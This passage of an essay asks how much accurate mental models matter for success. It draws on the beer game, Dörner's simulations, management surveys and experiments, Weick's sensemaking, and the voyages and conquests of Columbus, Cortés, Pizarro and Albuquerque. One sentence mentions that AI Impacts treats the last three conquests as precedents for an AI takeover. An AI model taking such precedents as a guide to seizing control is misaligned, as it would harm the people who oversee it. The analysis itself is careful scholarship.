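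Suppose a player needs 10 extra cases, has *α* = 0.65, and waits three weeks for delivery. If *β* = 0, they order 6.5 extra cases in the first week, see no change in their stock, and order another 6.5 in each of the next two weeks, for a total of nearly 20. If *β* = 1, they subtract what they have already ordered and order 6.5, then 2.3, then 0.8, for a total of just under 10. One of Sterman's factory managers had almost exactly *α* = 0.65 and *β* = 0. His weekly orders peaked at 50 cases, although his distributor's had peaked at 20, and his stock later reached 69. The average *β* across all players was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of the beer on its way into account.

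After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew orders rising to a peak of 12 to 40 cases and then collapsing. They blamed the customers for their losses, and many said that better forecasts would have helped. Some refused to believe the real figures. This false theory did more harm than Kempton's valve theory of the thermostat because it led players to look for the remedy in the wrong place. As Sterman points out, a manager who ignores beer already on order will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

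The benchmark shows that a player can do well without understanding the whole system. The rule uses only information the players had and contains no model of the other three firms or of why orders swing, yet with *α* and *β* both set to 1 it did far better than the players did. The comparison is a little unfair because Sterman found the best settings by simulating the game many times. But any player could have followed the most important one, counting all the beer already on order, using their own record sheet.

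Later experiments removed the uncertainty about customer demand. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues told all four players that demand would stay at four cases a week. They started the game in balance, so each player only had to keep ordering four, but orders still swung. Many players said afterwards that they couldn't predict what their teammates would do, and a nervous player who orders a few extra cases for safety is enough to set off the swings.

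The swings in orders shrank when the researchers announced the best ordering rule to everyone, and when they replaced the three teammates with computers that followed it. Most people still gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Giving each player some spare stock at the start also helped, because a teammate's mistake was then less likely to leave them short and panicking, though it didn't correct anybody's beliefs. *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect* (Wu and Katok, 2005) reports smaller swings when teams practised first and then worked out a strategy together.

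### A simulated town and a simulated region

In *The Logic of Failure*, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes simulations that gave people much more to manage. In one, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town modeled with more than 2,000 variables. In another, 12 people had dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, and tried to improve the lives of its farmers and herders.

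In Tanaland, a typical player improved medical care and the food supply, and things went well for several years. But because fewer people died, the population grew faster than the harvests, until the player could no longer prevent a famine. The player's beliefs about medicine and farming were broadly right, but their mental model left out the most important link between the two, and the early results didn't reveal this gap.

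In the Lohhausen simulation, the better mayors asked more questions about why things happened and checked their guesses, while the worse ones tended to treat their first guess as the truth. Intelligence tests predicted performance poorly. Dörner also found that people often made a decision and never checked its results, even though that information was available. He called such decisions ballistic because, like cannonballs, they are not steered after launch.

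In a simpler experiment, Dörner's participants had to keep a cold store at a set temperature using a dial that took effect only after a delay. Many turned the dial back and forth, much as the beer game's players raised and then cut their orders, and some came to believe that particular numbers on the dial were good or bad.

These simulations are better evidence of how people go wrong than of how often they do. Only twelve people played, and Dörner and his team both built the worlds and decided what counted as doing well. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, argue that later researchers over-corrected by concentrating on reliable measurement and losing sight of what makes such problems complex.

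### Putting a number on a manager's mental model

Dörner and Sterman mostly inferred people's mental models from their mistakes. The management researchers Michael Shayne Gary and Robert Wood measured the models separately and then compared them with profits. They found in *Mental models, decision rules, and performance heterogeneity* (2011) that people with more accurate models used better decision rules and earned more.

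In the experiment, 63 MBA students launched a new product in a computer simulation and managed it for 40 quarters, setting its price and production capacity. A harder version added a marketing budget and a competitor. Gary and Wood's earlier paper on the same experiment, *Mental Models, Decision Making and Performance in Complex Tasks*, describes the test students took after three practice runs. For pairs of variables, such as orders and backlog, students had to say whether either affected the other and in which direction. Each question had nine possible answers, so guessing would score 11%.

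In Gary and Wood's *Unpacking Mental Models through Lab Experiments*, the students' accuracy scores ranged from 32% to 81% and averaged 56%. A score 11 points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 22% to 40% more profit. For accuracy on the key principles alone, chiefly how a product spreads through a market, the increase was 17% to 38%. Among the 43 students who came back 15 weeks later, scores still predicted profits after controlling for confidence and results on a business-school entrance test. However, the difficulty of the version of the game they had played mattered considerably more than their scores.

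A link between scores and profits could mean that talented students did well at both. Gary and Wood addressed much of this concern in a second experiment, with 69 graduate students and a different business simulation, by randomly choosing who received a diagram of the main causal relationships. Students with the diagram scored about 66% on those relationships and earned around $245 million, against 56% and $134 million for students without it. Students whose diagrams also showed time delays knew more about the delays but earned about the same as those with the plain diagram. The diagram may also have helped in ways other than making beliefs more accurate, for instance by showing people which numbers to watch.

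Gary and Wood conclude that decision makers need accurate knowledge of only the key principles of their business environment, so these results don't support requiring an accurate model of the whole environment. A manager's model can have large gaps as long as it gets those principles right.

A manager's mental model can miss a real causal link (a blind spot) or include one that doesn't exist (a superstition). In a computer simulation, Martignoni, Menon and Siggelkow (2016), *Consequences of Misspecified Mental Models*, found that these two errors have opposite effects on how much a manager explores, and therefore on performance. Two managers whose models contain the same number of errors can perform very differently.

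### What separates the successes from the failures

The tasks differ in four ways that might explain why poor mental models did little harm in some and a lot in others.

| Task | When players see results | When an action takes effect | Undoing a mistake | Copying a good solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar factory | Every turn | The same turn, with a knock-on effect on the next | One good move usually does it | Players can repeat a move that worked |
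| Wheel chains | After every trial | Within half a minute | The next trial starts afresh | The next student receives the exact design |
| Beer game | Every week | About four weeks later | Players can't cancel an order | Not within a game |
| Lohhausen and Tanaland | When players ask | Sometimes years later | Some damage is permanent | Not within a run |
| Product launch | Every quarter | Often several quarters later | Hard within a run, but players can start again | Players can repeat their own earlier strategy |

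The delay between an action and its effect distinguishes the tasks people did well from those they did badly much more clearly than the frequency of feedback does. The wheel and the sugar factory respond at once, and the other three tasks don't. Beer game players saw their stock every week but still did badly, because their stock mostly reflected orders they had placed a month earlier.

The table covers only five tasks, and those with long delays also make mistakes harder to undo, so it can't prove that delay is responsible. But Ernst Diehl and John Sterman deliberately varied the delay in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), and people managing a simulated inventory did worse as it grew longer. The product launch helps to separate the effect of delay from that of being able to start again. Players had three practice runs, three more on the same day and three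 after 15 weeks. They improved considerably over the practice runs and very little afterwards, and Gary and Wood thought that better decisions could still raise performance by up to 100%. Copying seems to help but not to be enough on its own, since the beer game players who heard the best ordering rule did better but mostly still undercounted their orders.

Part of the contrast also arises because researchers judged the wheel chains mainly by how much they improved, and the beer players by how far they fell short of a near-ideal score. By the beer game's standard, the sugar factory results would also look like a failure, since the Bonn students were on target about 30% of the time and a player who knew the equation could have been on target about 83% of the time.

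Delay hurts performance by leaving fewer chances to learn from mistakes and correct them. The factory manager who ordered for three weeks before any beer arrived was in effect making one large decision, and he couldn't reverse it by the time he saw it was wrong. A wheel-builder with equally poor understanding made five separate decisions and learned from each. When actions overlap, as the manager's orders did, a planner needs some model of what its earlier actions are still going to do, but the beer game suggests that this part of the model can be very small.

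## Surveys of managers' beliefs and their firms' results

Gary and Wood could score their students' mental models exactly, because they had written the rules of the simulated market. No one knows the full rules of a real market, so researchers usually test managers' understanding by asking them questions and comparing the answers with company accounts or industry statistics. With enough firms, they can also check whether the managers whose answers are closest to the records run the more profitable firms.

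### Asking managers and checking the records

*Opening Pandora's Box* (Starbuck and Mezias, 1996) describes two studies from the 1970s that made this comparison, mainly to test a popular questionnaire about how uncertain managers found their surroundings. The researchers assumed that managers in volatile markets would report more uncertainty. Tosi, Aldag and Storey compared the answers of 102 managers from 22 firms with volatility figures calculated from financial reports and industry statistics. The correlations ran from −0.29 to 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Downey, Hellriegel and Slocum made the same comparison for 51 division heads at one conglomerate and found correlations from −0.24 to 0.21.

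Both groups mostly blamed their measures. Starbuck and Mezias wondered whether the managers were simply wrong, and expected to find many other studies on that question. They searched a database of business research covering 1986 to mid-1992 and found none.

They then tried to do such a study themselves and learned why it was so rare. If an industry is growing by 10% a year, a manager used to 3% may call it "dynamic" and one used to 30% may call it "static", though both know the correct figure. Other survey questions have no correct answer. For example, nobody can say how much a firm's strategy has added to its profits without knowing what the profits would have been otherwise.

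The records have problems too. American researchers usually define an industry by a government code, but only five of the 70 managers Starbuck and Mezias questioned could match their market to a code. The others described markets such as "Jewish inground burial" and "alkaline batteries". One check of a standard financial database also found errors in 30% of its figures for research spending.

Mezias and Starbuck (2003), in *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*, look back on two of their own studies. In one, they asked executive MBA students, who are working managers, questions with numerical answers. About 35% of the answers were within 11% of the true figure, another 35% were too low by 75% to 100%, and 24% were too high by 200% to 4,800%. A manager who was 4,800% too high would estimate $10 million as $490 million. Managers with more job experience did no better. In the other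 study, at a very large company, 40% to 80% answered "I don't know".

Only about 6% of the MBA students' answers fell between the good ones and the wildly wrong ones. If managers perceived their surroundings only vaguely, many of their errors should be moderate. Some respondents may have answered a different question, for example by giving the size of their local market when the researchers had looked up the national one. Others may never have needed the number. The economist Sidney Winter, replying to Mezias and Starbuck, argued that only a small part of the available information matters to a firm's strategy. In the terms used earlier, a manager's model may lack coverage of situations the firm never faces.

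Accuracy also varies by topic. Sutcliffe (1994), in *What Executives Notice*, studied how accurately top management teams perceived their markets' instability and munificence (how much a market offers the firms in it). How much information firms gathered about their surroundings affected both perceptions. Centralised decision-making affected only perceptions of instability, while the length of time the team had worked together and the variety of its members' careers affected only perceptions of munificence. So a team that judges one feature of its market well may be no better than other teams at judging the other.

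Her method probably makes the executives look more accurate than they were, because she averaged the answers within each team. If the market is growing by 10%, and one executive thinks the figure is 2% while another thinks it is 18%, their average is exactly right although both are badly wrong. Starbuck and Mezias treat this as a flaw in the research, but it matters less if the executives pool their opinions before deciding, since the firm then acts on something like the average.

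### Do accurate managers get better results?

A few researchers then compared the accuracy of managers' beliefs with their firms' performance. L. J. Bourgeois did so first, reporting in 1985 that firms did better when their executives' sense of uncertainty matched the real volatility of their industry. He surveyed 99 executives from only 20 firms, and he too averaged their answers within teams. In 1990 McCabe ran a similar test on airlines and container companies, and found a marginal link in one industry and none in the other.

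*Human Resource Management Practices and the Importance of Managers' Perceptions* (Castrogiovanni, Garrigos-Simon and Peris-Ortiz, 2011) compared hotel chief executives' views of how the internet would affect tourism with those of industry experts, collected in 2002. It counted executives' views as accurate when they agreed with the experts, who were themselves forecasting. The executives with the most accurate views tended to choose the strategy most closely tied to good results.

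Sund, in *Perceptual Accuracy, Knowledge Calibration and Performance in the Context of Environmental Issues*, avoided vague scales by asking hotel directors about a single, almost certain trend. Official projections had the share of Swiss people aged 65 and over rising from about 15.5% in 2006 to 23% by 2030. Sund told the directors that someone had predicted an increase in the number of elderly people by 2025, and asked how likely that increase was. The 254 who replied gave an average of 47%, and about two-thirds said 50% or less.

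Directors who gave higher, and so more accurate, probabilities also rated their hotels' overall performance slightly higher. The correlation was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in these ratings. It was 0.14 for profitability compared with competitors, and 0.11 for occupancy, which is too weak to tell from chance in a sample of this size. The link was no clearer after allowing for how much each hotel depended on older guests, although one would expect the error to matter most where that dependence was greatest. Sund reports an association between accuracy and performance in the summary, but describes the evidence for it as very limited in the discussion.

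Even that may be an overestimate. The directors rated their own hotels, and those ratings were linked to their confidence in their estimates (0.20) at least as strongly as to the accuracy of the estimates. A director who tends to give high numbers to everything would look both accurate and successful in this survey. Occupancy, which leaves less room for opinion, had the weakest link to accuracy.

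Correlations of this size are also very common in this kind of research. Starbuck (2004), in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, reports that his colleague Jane Webster tallied more than 13,000 correlations in three management and psychology journals, and that they averaged about 0.09. Someone who picked two variables at random from these studies would find a "statistically significant" link about two times out of three. Starbuck had seen a related pattern in studies of whether strategic planning makes firms more profitable. An early study found a fairly strong link, but the correlation shrank towards zero as other researchers tried to improve on that study.

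On the other hand, bad measurement can hide a real link. If *a* is the share of the variation in the accuracy scores that reflects real accuracy, and *b* is the same for performance, then random errors reduce the correlation to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*)

If half the variation in each measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.25. Given what Starbuck and Mezias found about questionnaires and records, half may be about right. The surveys are therefore consistent with accuracy mattering a fair amount or hardly at all.

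The relationship may also be curved. *The high cost of accurate knowledge* (Sutcliffe and Weber, 2003) compared executives' views of their markets with their companies' later financial results. Companies whose executives were moderately accurate did better than those whose executives were highly accurate or highly inaccurate. A linear correlation can miss this hump-shaped pattern, which might explain some of the mixed results, although Sund's plots showed no hump.

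Sutcliffe and Weber also found better results among companies whose executives viewed events positively and felt they had little control over them. They argue that companies gain more by improving how executives interpret information than by collecting more of it. Assembling an accurate picture takes time and money, and past some point it may not be worth it. But poor results might also lead a company to study its market unusually closely, which would produce the same pattern of worse results among the most accurate firms.

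### Getting people moving

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, gave researchers a reason to expect weak links between the accuracy of managers' beliefs and their firms' results. His idea of sensemaking describes how people in organisations turn confusing events into an account they can act on. He held that the account needs to be plausible more than it needs to be accurate, because its main purpose is to get people to act, and they can then learn from what happens. Sutcliffe similarly suggested in 1994 that accuracy may matter less than "having some map that brings order to the world and prompts action".

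A hypothetical baker opens a shop near a station because she believes commuters will buy loaves on their way to work. They ask for coffee instead, and within a month she is running a profitable café. Her false belief was useful because it led her to open a shop where she could find out what commuters wanted, which a year of studying bread sales might not have told her.

Her mistake did little harm, she learned about it quickly, and she was willing to heed the evidence. Weick included the last of these conditions in his advice that a leader should give people confidence, get them moving "in some general direction", and make sure that they look closely at what happens. Most beer game players acted every week without looking closely enough at their own orders.

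Starbuck thinks a satisfying explanation is dangerous because people stop searching once they feel that they understand. In 1966 he spent weeks trying to explain some puzzling results from a business game, and eventually had a complete and logical theory of how the variables were related. The theory was so unlike the one he had started with that he went back to the raw data, where he found that the puzzling results came from a clerical error. His assistant had left out two minus signs.

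### The map of the Pyrenees

Weick's favourite illustration was a story about soldiers who found their way back through the Alps with a map of the Pyrenees. A young Hungarian lieutenant sends out a small reconnaissance unit, and it snows for two days. When the unit does not come back, he believes he has sent his men to their deaths, but they return on the third day. They tell him they had thought they were lost and were waiting for the end when one of them found a map in his pocket. It calmed them down. They camped, sat out the storm, and then used the map to get their bearings. The lieutenant discovers the mistake when he asks to see the map.

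The usual moral is that when you are lost, any old map will do. The story spread widely through management teaching, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman retold it in a 2009 talk about confidence.

Weick first used the story in 1982, in an article with Robert Swieringa that presented it as "an incident that happened during military maneuvers in Switzerland". In 2006 Basbøll and Graham, in *Substitutes for strategy research*, traced his wording to a poem by the Czech immunologist Miroslav Holub, which the *Times Literary Supplement* had printed in English translation in 1977. Basbøll put the two texts side by side in a blog post, *Karl Weick and I* (2006). Apart from the line breaks, they match almost word for word. Weick replied that he had lost the original and had reconstructed the story as best he could. He said that if he were doing it again, he would only add a footnote reading "source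 unknown".

Holub credited the story to Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Hungarian biochemist who had served in the First World War as a medical student. Oscar Hechter, a medical researcher, told an earlier version in the proceedings of a conference on cell membranes in 1972, saying that he had heard it from Szent-Györgyi. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes Hechter's version in a 2012 blog post, *“Any old map will do” meets “God is in every leaf of every tree”*. Basbøll searched Szent-Györgyi's own writings and did not find the story. It therefore rests on second-hand reports from more than fifty years after the event, which may never have happened.

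Weick said he had used the story only as one of many examples to illustrate a general idea, and the idea could be right even if Szent-Györgyi made the story up. Some organisation theorists agree that it doesn't matter whether the story is true. Gelman and Basbøll (2013) disagree in *To Throw Away Data*. They doubt audiences would have found the argument so convincing if Weick had told them they were hearing a poem.

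They also point out that Weick could change the lesson. In the 1980s he discussed the story with Robert Engel, a Wall Street executive, who suggested that a leader out with the troops might have known the map was wrong and used it anyway. Weick took this to describe the situation leaders generally face and concluded that they should get people moving. But the soldiers in the poem say that the map calmed them and that they pitched camp, and in Hechter's version the sergeant who led the scouts thought the map was genuine. In a later paper, *When do stories work?*, Gelman and Basbøll (2014) argue that a story is useful as evidence only if its details are fixed well enough to contradict the person telling it.

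Without a real event behind it, Weick's argument loses its one memorable case of a false map bringing people home, along with any chance of finding out how it did so. If the soldiers survived because they stopped walking in a blizzard, any map would have worked, and something other than a map might have too. If they afterwards matched the map's ridges and valleys to the ones around them, either they were very lucky or they noticed the mismatches and corrected for them, and the second would be real support for Weick. The surviving versions of the story don't show which happened. Even with a well-documented case, the problem of selecting only successes would remain. In a comment on Gelman's post, Basbøll made the related complaint that Weick gives no help in telling the situations where a false map will do from those where it won't.

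### When success shapes the beliefs

Surveys can't settle the argument either, partly because a firm's results can affect what its managers believe. A profitable firm can pay for market research and keep experienced staff, so success may make its managers' beliefs more accurate. But success may instead make managers complacent, while those at a struggling firm may learn a lot about their market because they are frightened. Managers may also adjust their accounts to fit the results, for example by remembering the market as easy to understand when sales are rising. Measuring results after beliefs, as Sutcliffe and Weber did, solves only part of the problem, because firms that did well last year are more likely to do well this year.

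Surveys also reach only firms that still exist. They can show that people run working companies while being wrong by huge margins about facts that someone can look up. This fits Gary and Wood's conclusion that managers need to be accurate only about the key principles. But the surveys provide little evidence about whether these managers were wrong about those principles, and none about how many firms failed because their leaders were wrong about them.

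To test whether better thinking leads to better results, a researcher has to change how some managers think and leave others alone. Gary and Wood did this with their diagram of causal relationships, but only in a simulated market. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues did something similar with real firms in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020).

### Teaching founders to test their theories

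Camuffo and colleagues randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and gave each group ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether their idea was workable. They taught one group to approach this as a scientist would, by setting out a theory of why their idea should succeed, working out what would be true if the theory were right, and testing it carefully. The other founders followed their own intuitions about how to assess their ideas. The researchers collected data from every firm 16 times over about a year.

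The founders who had learned to test their theories earned more revenue. They were also more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to give up altogether. Camuffo and colleagues explain this as a gain in precision. A proper test makes a founder less likely to pursue a bad idea that looks promising, or to abandon one that would have worked despite looking bad.

In 2024 Camuffo and a larger team published a replication covering 759 firms in four trials, including the original. Founders with the scientific training were more likely to drop their idea, and they tended to make a few major changes of direction, while the other founders more often made none or kept changing. This fits the view that the training helped people recognise a bad idea and settle on a better one, though it also made them more doubtful in general. The revenue result calls for more caution than the results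 on dropping ideas, because many start-ups earn little or nothing in their first year and a few successful firms can have a large effect on a group's average.

The training gave founders no facts about their markets, so the trials don't show that a founder needs an accurate model at the start. They do count against the idea that any plausible account is good enough. Both groups had an account of their business, acted on it, and had learned how to get feedback. The trained founders did better because they had a way of finding out that their account was wrong, although the design can't separate the benefit of writing down a theory from the benefit of testing it. Weick tells people to look closely at what happens, but the control group's results suggest that people don't do this very well without help.

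Most of these founders were also at an early stage and had not yet built much around an idea, so they could drop it with fairly little loss. Leaders who have committed their ships, their money or their lives to a false belief have fewer chances to act on what they learn.

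## Conquests and voyages made on false beliefs

Christopher Columbus, Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque all pursued goals that took years, far from help, in places they knew little about. AI Impacts treats the last three as precedents for an AI takeover. The four men are hard to use as evidence, though, because most of what historians know about their beliefs comes from documents that they or their companions wrote to win money, favour or a pardon. A false statement in a letter to a king may be an honest mistake or a lie.

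### Columbus and the width of the ocean

Columbus wanted to reach eastern Asia by sailing west from Spain. He carried a letter of introduction to the Great Khan, the Mongol emperor of China, although the Mongols had lost power there in 1368. Educated Europeans knew that the earth was round, but they doubted Columbus's estimate of how much ocean lay between Spain and Japan. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison explains how Columbus got the estimate so wrong in *Christopher Columbus, Mariner*.

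Columbus took his figure for the width of Europe and Asia, 225 degrees, from the ancient geographer Marinus of Tyre. He added 28 degrees for China and 30 for Japan, based on Marco Polo's account. He also misread a ninth-century Muslim geographer and concluded that a degree was only 45 nautical miles long.

| | Columbus | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees from Portugal east to Japan | 283 | about 150 |
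| Degrees of ocean from the Canary Islands west to Japan | 68 | about 201 |
| Length of a degree at the equator, in nautical miles | 45 | 60 |
| Distance from the Canaries west to Japan, in nautical miles | 2,400 | 10,600 |

The ocean figures are 360 degrees minus the width of the land and another 9 degrees, because the Canaries lie 9 degrees further west than Portugal. At their latitude a degree of longitude is about 53 nautical miles, 12% shorter than at the equator, so the true distance across 201 degrees of ocean is about 10,600 nautical miles. Columbus's own figures give about 2,700, and he settled on 2,400. With the right length for a degree he would still have calculated only about 3,600, so most of his error came from overestimating the width of Asia.

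The Portuguese king's advisers rejected Columbus's plan in about 1485. A Spanish commission under Hernando de Talavera, the queen's confessor, rejected it in 1490, reporting that the ocean was far larger than Columbus supposed. Morison accepts all the commission's arguments except the last, that God would not have hidden valuable lands from his people for so long. The objectors were right about the distance but wrong to rule out unknown lands. Columbus was also wrong about what lay in the way, since he expected some islands but not a continent. He took 33 days to cross about 3,000 nautical miles of open ocean. At that pace, reaching Japan would have taken nearly four months, and no ship of the time could have carried enough food and water.

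Columbus had reasons to want the low estimate to be true. The historian Nicolás Wey-Gómez studied the notes Columbus made in a geographical treatise by Pierre d'Ailly, which was more than eighty years out of date. According to Caltech, where Wey-Gómez teaches, the treatise made Asia look close and suggested that lands at the same latitude have the same products. This was encouraging for someone who had seen the gold Portugal was getting from tropical Africa.

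Columbus's knowledge of the winds was much better. On voyages to West Africa he had noticed that steady easterly winds blow around the latitude of the Canaries, so he started from there. Portuguese captains who tried to sail west from the Azores, further north, had to fight the wind. Morison considers this the plain reason Columbus found land and they did not. Columbus also overestimated the distance he sailed by about 9%, but he did so consistently, so the error didn't stop him finding his way home. He gave his crew a second, shorter set of figures to keep them calm, and these turned out to be closer to the truth.

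By 6 October the ships had covered more than 2,400 miles, and there was no sign of Japan. Columbus changed course the next day to follow flocks of birds. According to the account Morison believes, he promised his captains on 9 October that he would turn back if they did not find land within three days. They sighted the Bahamas on 12 October.

Reaching land did not correct Columbus's model. His *Diary* records on 24 October that he believed Cuba was Japan, relying on the islanders' signs "because I do not understand their tongue". By 1 November he was certain that it was the Chinese mainland, and the next day he sent a man who knew some Arabic inland to look for its king. These entries need some caution. King's College London's *Introduction to Christopher Columbus, Journal of the first voyage* notes that virtually everything known about the voyage comes from a digest by Bartolomé de las Casas,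 a historian with strong political commitments. But Wey-Gómez agrees that Columbus never admitted he had not reached the Far East.

Columbus therefore failed to achieve his stated goal. His contract with the Spanish monarchs was looser, promising him titles and a tenth of the profits if he found "certain islands and mainlands in the Ocean Sea", and by that standard he succeeded. Like the baker whose shop became a café, he made a mistake that led him to something valuable. But unlike the baker, who had put herself where she could learn from her customers, he had sailed towards a place he could not have reached alive, and he survived because there was a continent in the way that he did not know about.

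### Cortés and his letters to the king

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. He had left Cuba without its governor's permission and needed a success large enough to excuse this. When he heard about the Aztec empire, he decided to claim it for Charles V, the king of Spain. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps a quarter of a million people.

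Cortés got much of what he needed to know through two interpreters. Jerónimo de Aguilar was a Spaniard who had learned Maya after a shipwreck, and Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called Doña Marina, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztec language. Cortés soon learned that the Aztecs took tribute from the surrounding cities, many of which hated them. After a short war with Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, he gained its people as his most important allies. He also brought a method from earlier Spanish campaigns, capturing the local ruler and governing through him.

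Cortés's false beliefs are much harder to identify. He wrote to the king that Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, had welcomed him, agreed to become a Spanish vassal, and submitted to house arrest a week later, and that he had then controlled the empire for over five months. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, doubts this because 500 men who depended on the city for every meal could not have arrested its emperor without causing chaos. She cites the historian Francis Brooks, who noted that Cortés contradicted himself about whether Moctezuma was a prisoner, and that in all those months he made no effort to tell anyone outside Mexico about his triumph. Andrés de Tapia, another conquistador, recalled that the Spaniards could not go further than a musket shot from their quarters without permission.

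Townsend thinks the arrest really happened in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez arrived to seize Cortés. The king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés had a strong motive to claim an early surrender. If she is right, much of what looks like a false belief was a legal argument. But she thinks Cortés did misunderstand why Moctezuma had let him into the city. She argues that Moctezuma knew the Spaniards won battles in the open, and that heavy losses near his capital would have encouraged his subjects to revolt.

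Whatever Cortés believed, governing through Moctezuma did not work for long. Cortés won over most of Narváez's men and returned to a city in revolt, where holding the emperor prisoner no longer protected him. The Spaniards fled at night along the causeways, losing between 400 and 600 men and at least 1,000 of their Tlaxcalan allies. Cortés then changed his plan. He gathered reinforcements, built forts along the road to the coast and ships to fight on the lake, and returned in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and a far larger allied army. Tenochtitlan fell that August after a long siege. Cortés had won the empire for his king, but the rich capital he had hoped to take over was in ruins.

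### Who believed the Spaniards were gods

In the popular account of the conquest of Mexico, the Aztecs took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had promised to return from the east that very year, and were too awed to resist. If this were true, the conquest would be weak evidence about the quality of Cortés's mental model, because his success would have depended mostly on his opponents' mistake.

Townsend argues that there is very little evidence that the Aztecs took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl. Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. The claim appeared in print in 1552, in a book by his former secretary, who had never been to the Americas, and the full version with Quetzalcoatl dates from the 1560s. Cholula, the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was prominent, was also the one that mounted a concerted attack on Cortés on his way to the capital. The Aztecs did call the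 Spaniards *teotl*, and the Spaniards translated this as "god", but the word could also mean a powerful or capricious being, or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony. Cortés once sent a scarred, half-blind and lame old musketeer to frighten some villagers as a *teotl*, an odd choice if the word meant a glorious deity.

Some of the best-known testimony about Moctezuma's terror comes from a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Indigenous students in the 1550s and 1560s. The old men they interviewed could describe the fighting well, but they had not been in Moctezuma's council. Townsend suspects that the students, whose families had been priests and nobles, preferred a story in which their elders had foreseen the disaster. Her argument about their motives is partly guesswork, but there is a stronger reason to doubt the testimony, which is that it was recorded decades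 after the events.

The historian Matthew Restall is similarly sceptical about the conquerors' accounts in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) summarises the myths Restall disputes, including the idea that a few great men won the Americas for the crown. Many of the conquerors were Indigenous or African, and the Spaniards were freelancers rather than royal soldiers. In a later edition, Restall said he had trusted some sources too much, including Sahagún. According to The New York Review of Books, his later book on Cortés and Moctezuma treats European accounts of the conquest as a mixture of myth and history that served political ends.

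In Townsend's account, Moctezuma had a fairly accurate model of the Spaniards. He posted lookouts on the coast after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and when Cortés landed he sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. Near the end he, or someone speaking for him, told his people that they were no match for the Spaniards. The Aztecs also learned quickly. They made longer spears to use against horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire. They sank a captured cannon because they had neither the powder nor the skill to use it. But they still lacked steel and ocean-going ships, so having a better model did not guarantee that they would win.

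### Pizarro's third attempt

Pizarro set out to conquer and govern Peru under a contract from the Spanish crown. He had already failed twice. His first expedition from Panama, in 1524, gained little and turned back. During the second, his pilot captured a trading raft carrying gold, silver and fine cloth, and Pizarro later visited Tumbes, a prosperous Inca port. He brought back local boys to train as interpreters. He had about thirty years' experience in the Caribbean and Panama, and he knew what Cortés had done in Mexico.

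Pizarro's knowledge of Peru was out of date. When he returned to Tumbes in 1532, he found it in ruins. The emperor Huayna Capac had died, and two of his sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, had fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro marched inland with 168 men to Cajamarca, where Atahualpa, who had just won the war, was camped with an army of tens of thousands. Both leaders were guessing about the other when the Spaniards ambushed and captured Atahualpa in the town square. Spanish witnesses reported that he had been planning to capture the Spaniards and keep their horses.

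Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards killed him in July 1533 after hearing a rumour that an Inca army was coming to free him. Scouts found no such army. Pizarro may have believed the rumour, or he may have wanted an excuse. He then backed another of Huayna Capac's sons, Manco, as emperor, and misjudged him badly. Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for months. Andean allies helped the Spaniards hold out.

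Pizarro achieved his goal, becoming governor of Peru and very rich, but his control was weaker than the usual story implies. Followers of his former partner Diego de Almagro murdered him in 1541, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. The evidence is also thinner than for Mexico. Dyck cites the archaeologist R. Alan Covey, who observes that few contemporaries recorded the last days of Inca rule and that Spaniards who took no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts.

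### Albuquerque and the straits

Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, planned to take control of the Indian Ocean spice trade from Muslim merchants by holding a base in India and three ports that ships could hardly avoid: Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, Aden near the mouth of the Red Sea, and Malacca on the strait leading to China.

Some of Albuquerque's beliefs were as strange as Columbus's. The Portuguese believed the ruler of Ethiopia was Prester John, a legendary Christian king of great wealth, and Albuquerque hoped to ally with him. According to the *Commentaries* that his son compiled, Albuquerque thought the Ethiopians could ruin Egypt by diverting the Nile, and asked the king of Portugal for rock-cutters from Madeira to do the work.

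Albuquerque knew the ports he attacked much better. A local privateer named Timoji told him in 1510 that Goa, on India's west coast, was weakly defended, and the city fell easily. Its ruler came back with a large army about three months later and drove the Portuguese out. The monsoon then trapped their ships in the river for weeks, but they escaped, found reinforcements and retook Goa in November. At Malacca in 1511, a Portuguese prisoner inside the city smuggled out information, and Chinese merchants in the harbour lent Albuquerque vessels. His men took the main bridge in their first assault but could not hold it. About two weeks later he attacked again, using a tall Chinese ship to overlook the bridge, and took the city.

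When Albuquerque died in 1515, Portugal held Goa, Malacca and Hormuz but not Aden, so pepper could still reach Egypt through the Red Sea. That trade had largely recovered by the middle of the century. Many Muslim merchants had also moved from Malacca to rival ports. Albuquerque had completed most of the steps in his plan but had not fully achieved its purpose. His theory about the Nile did him no harm, because he never got far enough up the Red Sea to act on it.

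### What else explains the conquests

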